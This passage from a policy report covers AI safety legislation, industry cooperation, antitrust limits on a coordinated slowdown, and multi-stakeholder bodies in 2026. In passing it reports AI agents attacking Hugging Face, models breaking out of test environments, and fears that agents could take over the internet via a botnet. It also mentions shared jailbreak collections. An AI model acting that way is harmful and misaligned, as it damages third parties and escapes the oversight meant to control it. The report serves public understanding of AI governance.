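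|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Every advanced model needs approval | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
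| Closest research proposal | Pacing and liability | Licensing | Private certification under government oversight |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists incident reporting and civil penalties.

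The draft is also the first federal bill to deal directly with pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast frontier AI develops. The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models could make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop them. This might matter because, in Gan's model of a race between AI labs, a shared limit on computing power reduced the risk far more than extra spending on safety did. The centre could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated research. Apart from the emergency power to stop a model, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

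Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would put something like the administration's improvised system into law, but it would still face the objection that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe.

None of these bills was close to passing. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins, and the next one was a month away. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Representative Don Beyer said its sponsors wanted more advice from experts. It had one Republican sponsor, and the other bills had none. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking.

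### Campaigns, incidents and polls

Bullock dates the change in Washington's attitude toward AI risk to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the months before, the White House had dismissed security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws. Researchers had warned about such abilities for years, but the announcement of a model that had them seems to have persuaded policymakers more than the warnings did.

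Incidents can also change the text of a bill. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language to the FRONTIER Act on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Jacobs mentioned models that "break out of test environments" when she presented the SAFE AI Act. After an incident, legislators have a reason to act quickly and tend to use whatever proposals are ready. The FRONTIER Act was able to follow the June draft within seven weeks because most of the text already existed.

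Campaigners try to influence which proposals legislators choose. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the Senate's leaders with a broad coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and federal rules that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act has versions of all three, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards. The coalition may have influenced the drafters, but the drafters had also seen the same incidents and heard from many other people.

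Opinion polls probably have a weaker effect. In a poll Transformer published in December, voters said they want the next president to support slowing AI down. People can favour this without caring enough to change their vote, and a poll about a slowdown in general doesn't show support for any particular bill. But politicians respond to what they think voters want. In the same series, Trahan urged Democrats to deliver the safeguards voters are asking for, and Republican representative Nathaniel Moran urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

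### Did the research make a difference?

It is hard to tell how much research influenced each of these cases, because each had several causes. For example, nobody can know what Newsom would have signed in 2025 without the California report. Accounts of these cases also tend to exaggerate the role of research, because researchers and their funders want credit for successes, and politicians like to cite experts for decisions they would have made anyway.

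A careful investigator can still look for evidence that would be unlikely if the research had made no difference. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent belief that a report shaped a bill. If the report did shape it, there is a 90 percent chance that the bill would contain a certain clause. How much the clause proves depends on how likely it was to appear anyway:

- **A common idea**, such as publishing safety plans, might have had a 70 percent chance of appearing without the report. Finding it raises the belief only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or 36 percent.
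- **An unusual idea** might have had only a 10 percent chance. Finding it raises the belief to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a general resemblance between a paper and a law is weak evidence that the paper influenced the law. For example, the SAFE AI Act's limits on development inputs resemble the limit in Gan's model, but AI executives had also been calling publicly for a slowdown, which could explain the limits too.

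Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 a few weeks after the working group published its report, and his office named the group as the source. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so the group didn't introduce those ideas to California. It more likely helped by picking out the parts of the vetoed bill that Newsom could accept and giving him expert support for signing them. New York's legislature passed a similar bill without waiting for California, which suggests that some state would have passed much of the content even without the group.

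Frontier safety frameworks are stronger evidence that research influences law. Companies adopted METR's idea voluntarily, and state laws then required it. Dated documents record each step, and the idea was specific enough that several legislatures are unlikely to have invented it independently. But by the time legislators took it up, the largest companies were already writing frameworks, so requiring them was politically much easier than requiring something new.

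The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act can also be traced to earlier proposals. In 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* had proposed private certifiers under government oversight, and Fathom, a nonprofit, had campaigned for a market of independent verifiers. In supporters' statements collected by Capitol Releases, Fathom praises the bill, and AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, describes changes the sponsors made after feedback. Both groups have an interest in claiming influence. A researcher could test such a claim by comparing the drafts before and after AVERI's comments, then asking congressional staff who else had requested the same changes.

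An account of how proposals become law should also include those that failed. Researchers and advocates supported the audits, liability and transparency rules in SB 1047, but only the transparency rules made it into SB 53. A study of SB 53's final text alone would show the successes but not how much the opposition had removed.

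## What can competing AI companies do together?

While Congress was still debating its bills in late 2026, the largest American AI companies were cooperating on some safety problems. They exchanged warnings about attacks on their models, and three of them were planning a joint body to set safety standards. Companies find it harder to cooperate when they could lose their place in the market by doing so. An agreement to slow down development would ease the pressure to neglect safety, but it might be illegal.

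### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The six companies fund the Forum and their representatives sit on its board, so it is unlikely to do anything that most of them oppose. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

In October 2023 the founding companies and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside researchers. Its grants support work such as testing models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. This kind of cooperation is easy because every member can use the results and none loses customers. The sum is also tiny for companies that spend billions on computing, so the fund is weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice for safety.

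The Forum's main achievement is an agreement to share information, which all its members had signed by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get round or corrupt a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its rules, and poisoned training data.
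- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Rivals who meet to discuss unreleased products could easily end up discussing prices or launch dates too. The members' experts and lawyers therefore spent about a year defining what companies could share and setting up legal protections. Only members receive the information, and the agreement is limited to serious risks to national security and public safety.

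In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. Members had also written guidance and built test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about viruses that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum said its systems kept the exchanges confidential and complied with antitrust law. Next, it planned to try sharing information with frontier companies outside the Forum.

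The Forum said the exchange had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it didn't say how many warnings members had sent, how many came from each company or how often a warning led to a better safeguard. Without those figures, the public can't tell whether a company is receiving everyone else's warnings and sending none.

The Forum could publish the average time between one company discovering a jailbreak and the others blocking it. This figure would be useful and would not reveal any secrets. For example, if members blocked a shared jailbreak within two days but would have needed 30 days to find it themselves, sharing would remove four weeks in which an attacker could use it.

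In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also began using the Forum to share information about competitors that copy their models through distillation. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes the sharing as a way to protect the three companies' commercial advantage over cheaper Chinese models.

There is also a safety argument for the project. A copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader takes fewer risks the further ahead it is, so making it harder to catch up cheaply could leave more time for precautions. But the companies wrote their agreement for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not for the loss of OpenAI's customers to a cheaper chatbot. The commercial motive is enough to explain the project. A project aimed mainly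 at safety would concentrate on attempts to copy dangerous abilities.

### A standards body without a regulator

The Forum exchanges information and writes guidance, but it doesn't inspect its members. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more ambitious project, an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

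The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department already does some of this testing, but some people in the group thought it lacked the resources to do enough.

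The model for the authority is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms and can fine or expel them. The industry pays for FINRA, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies' plan includes industry funding and standards, but so far it has no legal requirement to join and no government agency overseeing the authority.

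The three companies had wanted the government involved. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the order didn't win enough support within the administration. 李 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

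The authority would also write the tests that determine which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to join in the first round. The three founders will bear costs that these rivals avoid if they stay out, but rivals that have to join later will face rules written by their competitors. Some people in the industry already worry that the authority could become a barrier to new companies.

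The authority had apparently not launched by early December. In September it had no chief executive, and nobody had said publicly what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

### Calls to slow down

Standards can make AI development safer without slowing it, but during 2026 some people inside the companies began asking for a slowdown as well. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", including Leo Gao, who said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

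In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for coming round to this view. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the research that produces the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

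Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believed that with current models, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Democracies and their companies would then agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

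Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Altman promised within a day or so that OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and a White House accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Limits on pace were harder, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

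### Why antitrust law matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend themselves by showing that they had good reasons. A judge could see an agreement between AI companies to hold back new models as a limit on output, like an agreement between oil producers to pump less.

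Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He starts from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger.

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk |
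|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Medium, because one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires all of them to stop at a certain capability | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

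A pause is more likely to hold if each company makes a firm commitment, can verify what the others are doing and can punish anyone who cheats. But those features are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement. Letting each company abandon the pause whenever it likes would reduce the legal risk, but it would also make the pause less useful.

Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's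 lawyers might still advise against risking years in court, especially since the plaintiffs could recover three times their losses.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The alleged harm is that paying subscribers would get slower improvements, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also quote Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

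The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. It will be difficult for them to prove an agreement, since rivals can announce similar plans without one. But the lawsuit shows that companies can face legal costs even for talking about a slowdown in public.

### Would an exemption help?

Amodei suggested a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The argument for an exemption is that companies will avoid even useful cooperation if a court might later punish them for it.

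Many antitrust lawyers think existing law leaves AI companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several established routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. One is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel, so this isn't a survey of the profession. Still, one expert warned, with good reason, that companies have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

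Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and the Trump administration makes the same accusation with the phrase "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and a slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader most.

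Outsiders can't be sure what the executives want, but what they would accept in return is some evidence. In his second essay, in November, Amodei supports a law that would let the government block dangerous models, including for companies' internal use. That would be an odd request if the only aim were to escape antitrust law. But Hashim judged the bill Anthropic was circulating to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

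Whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption depends on how they cooperate. The Forum's members have exchanged warnings since 2025 without one. Joint testing standards probably need only guidance, although Lawfare warns that this is less certain for work that requires access to rivals' unreleased models. A letter from the Justice Department also wouldn't stop private lawsuits. For a binding slowdown, a legal duty would be better than an exemption because it would also apply to companies that refuse to cooperate, and public officials would set the terms. The draft SAFE AI Act takes this approach.

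### What one company can do alone

A company that decides on its own to slow down takes little antitrust risk because it makes no agreement with competitors. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving AI capabilities.

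Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought it was slightly too low.

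The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to one training run. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, and better methods found during the wait can make the later run more productive. The forecasters estimated that Anthropic would recover more than 90 percent of the lost time.

Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research, this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Their estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

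These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, whereas he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The number of days is only part of the value of Anthropic's delay. If the company used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

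The greater weakness is that competitors don't have to follow. Anthropic had warned earlier in 2026 that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. Amodei calls his answer a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is Amodei's account of his own company, but OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with it. A rival would have to give up much more to match a training delay than to admit evaluators.

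### Lessons from nuclear power and chemicals

Other industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Teams that include staff from other utilities visit each plant roughly every two years, watch the operators at work and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so those with badly run plants have to face their peers. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums.

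Peer pressure sometimes failed until the government stepped in. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for changes, and the company's top executives soon left.

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. For more than a decade they largely assessed themselves, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

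Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members did not cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. A company could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found, however, that accidents were less common at members' plants. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

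| Body | Who has to join? | Who checks members? | What happens to a company that falls short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No law requires it, but every American nuclear operator belongs | Visiting teams that include peers | Criticism from other executives, higher premiums, possible action by the regulator |
| FINRA | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | FINRA's own examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
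| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the trade association | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nobody | Members choose what to share | No public penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (plan) | Undecided | Certified outside auditors | Undecided |

As Askell and colleagues suggested, INPO benefited from having a regulator behind it. It also sent in inspectors from outside each company. Utilities had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most had local monopolies at the time, so helping another plant didn't help a competitor, and a second meltdown anywhere could have ended nuclear power nationwide. AI companies share some of that danger, and Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But AI companies compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do, so peer pressure alone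 will probably work less well on them than it did on utilities.

The planned authority could get some government backing without a new federal law. If the three companies wrote its standards into their safety frameworks, California could seek fines under SB 53 if a company violated them. But the companies could later remove the standards, and those fines are a much weaker threat than closing a reactor.

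## What do partnerships of companies, civil society and academics achieve?

When AI companies write standards by themselves, most of the people an accident would harm have no say. Multi-stakeholder partnerships try to correct this by involving civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments. They have produced useful guidance and got opponents talking to each other, but there is much less evidence that they change what companies do. Of these partnerships, the process that wrote the EU's code of practice has the most power over AI companies, and it exists because a law called for it.

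### What each side brings and wants

Companies know how their models work, are the only ones who can change them, and often provide much of the money. In return, they want credibility, early influence over future rules and, if possible, one standard instead of several. Civil society groups notice harms that developers overlook, and their participation makes an agreement more credible. Academics can judge whether a proposed test measures anything useful, and they want access to companies' models and data.

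Civil society groups and academics can object when companies propose a "safety" rule that would mainly keep out competitors, while a body made up only of companies has little reason to. Compared with a regulator, a partnership can start before legislators have agreed on anything, work in several countries at once and revise its text within months, but it can't demand documents or fine anyone.

A company gains credibility as soon as a partnership announces that it has joined, while a civil society group achieves its aim only if the company later changes what it does. Companies can therefore be satisfied with a partnership that their critics consider a failure.

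### Partnership on AI

The oldest large partnership of this kind in AI is Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit that began in September 2016. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially funded it with multi-year grants. By 2024 it had 128 partner organisations in 16 countries, according to Partnership on AI (2025). Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as partners, but not Anthropic or xAI. Baidu's departure in 2020 left the partnership without a Chinese company, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*.

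Companies provided 53 percent of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, and philanthropists provided the rest. The organization's *Transparency and Governance* describes two protections against company control. The main corporate contributions go into the general budget, so a company can't pay for a particular project. The board also has equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, and it approves the overall strategy without deciding what individual projects conclude.

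Giving each side equal seats on a board can favour the companies. The first board had six directors from each side. If they decided by simple majority, a proposal would need seven votes, so neither side could pass anything without at least one vote from the other. Such a rule favours whichever side prefers to leave things as they are, which is usually the companies when no law covers the subject yet.

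Partnership on AI's main contribution on frontier AI is its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It worked with people from civil society, universities and companies including Meta and Microsoft, and released a draft in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. The draft was open for public comment until 15 January 2024. Many commenters pointed out that the original developer is only one of several organisations that handle a model. The 2024 version therefore added advice for organisations that adapt models, host them or build applications with them, with particular attention to open models.

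*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, gives developers a list of practices based on which of three types of model and four types of release they select. For example, a new model that can run commands on a user's computer could count as a frontier model, because the ability to act directly in the world is one of several signs that can each put a model in that category. For frontier models, the guidance favours starting with a staged release and restricted access, and publishing the weights only once adequate safeguards exist. If a later update adds major new abilities, the developer should go through the process again.

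This is sensible advice, and some of it is specific. Even for simple, specialised models, the minimum practices include deciding in advance when to withhold a model and publishing a "key ingredient list", which can include the computation used in training. But many of the practices apply only "as appropriate", and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. In November 2024, the Partnership's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered the guidance to European officials as an example to follow. By then, testing models and managing their risks were such common ideas that their appearance in a European text is weak evidence of where they came from.

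### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had learned from other members but saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly.

Access Now's other reason was that it wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. A body that includes both sellers and opponents of a product will struggle to call for a ban on it, and the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition.

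Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that its programmes were only two years old and that changing an industry takes time. She said companies had already made some incremental changes and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She declined to name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

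Lyons's request for patience was reasonable, but outsiders can't check an improvement if they don't know which company made it. The Partnership could take a firm position when its founders had less at stake. It opposed using algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, a market that probably mattered much less to the founders than facial recognition did to Amazon and Microsoft.

Other rights groups besides Access Now may have lost interest. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, and none of them is on the 2025 list of partners. They could have left for many reasons, including the staff time that membership took. The American Civil Liberties Union, which has also campaigned against facial recognition, is still on the list.

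### The Partnership's record after ten years

The Partnership, now in its tenth year, has published a lot and had some influence on other institutions. The US standards agency NIST cited the Partnership's 2025 report on how developers document the effects of their models. Eighteen organisations that support its framework on AI-generated media also submitted case studies for it to analyse. These case studies are more useful than signatures because outsiders can compare them with what the organisations do. Only part of the Partnership's work bears on catastrophic risk, including a framework for deciding when developers should prioritise detecting failures in AI agents as they happen. Much of the rest concerns workers, the media and discrimination.

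None of this shows how often a company changed a decision because of the Partnership, but two projects it has announced might help. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will report what they have done, and an annual report meant to examine whether those actions have real effects. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. Companies will presumably prefer to report their successes, so the annual report will be much more valuable if its writers can also investigate what companies leave out.

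### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came from a partnership that had a deadline and a basis in law. The AI Act leaves open most of the details of how developers should assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it required the European Commission's AI Office to help developers and others write a code that would fill them in.

Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel, so some of the people who study AI governance helped write the rules for AI. The experts published drafts in November, December and March and collected comments on each. They released the final version on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before developers' duties began.

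The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is limited to models with systemic risk, and it changed considerably between drafts:

- **Length:** The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version has 10.
- **Risks:** The early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final version always requires an assessment of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
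- **Outside evaluators:** The final version generally requires them, but it makes exceptions, for example if a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that the third draft narrowed the law they had agreed. Although the partnership gave civil society a large role, the change disappointed groups concerned with discrimination, which lost a firm requirement. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk kept the requirements they cared about most.

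In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, also objected to unequal access. They complained that model developers had attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. The Commission had a legal basis for treating developers differently, because under the AI Act the AI Office may invite them to help draw up the code, while civil society and academics may only "support the process". The chairs also needed to know whether companies could carry out a proposed measure. But in a private workshop, a company can claim that a rule is impossible to follow when it is only expensive, and no critic is there to question the claim.

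By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, even though it refused to sign the code. The Partnership on AI notes that the Commission and the EU's AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as meeting the act's requirements. Companies that sign can therefore use the code to show that they comply, while others have to show it some other way and should expect more questions. This gave companies a good reason to sign even if they disliked parts of the code.

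The penalties also make the code harder to ignore than most voluntary agreements. A company with a global turnover of €300 billion could be fined up to €9 billion for breaking the underlying law, far more than California can seek for a violation of SB 53. By early December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show whether the code has made any model safer. Its small evaluation unit will limit how many companies it can examine closely.

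### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent case produced ten principles with royal backing but no legal force. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to discuss shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts talks on international affairs, developed the text in confidential discussions. It published the principles on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

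Reports disagree about whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only contributors from these and other organisations, and quotes an OpenAI executive who "welcomed" the result. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) says the principles have no list of signatories. The safest reading is that the companies helped develop the text and support it publicly but have not formally committed to it.

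The principles would have committed them to very little anyway. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. A company could cite the first to justify delaying a model by a year or by a day. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that the principles carry no penalties and that nobody checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley says they aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

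Some of the notes under the principles are more specific. Under one, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, in areas such as health and justice. A journalist could test this by asking a company how someone would make such an appeal. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the text also recognises "potential existential risks". This makes it harder for the companies involved to dismiss the subject later.

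The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The King said the talks involved "robust debate" and some disagreement. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell which proposals the companies resisted. Knowing that might have been more informative than the ten principles everyone agreed on.

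### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have decades more experience with such bodies. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, studied multi-stakeholder initiatives for ten years. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, including Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with privacy and free expression online. The researchers read more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, interviewed hundreds of people and observed some of the initiatives' meetings.

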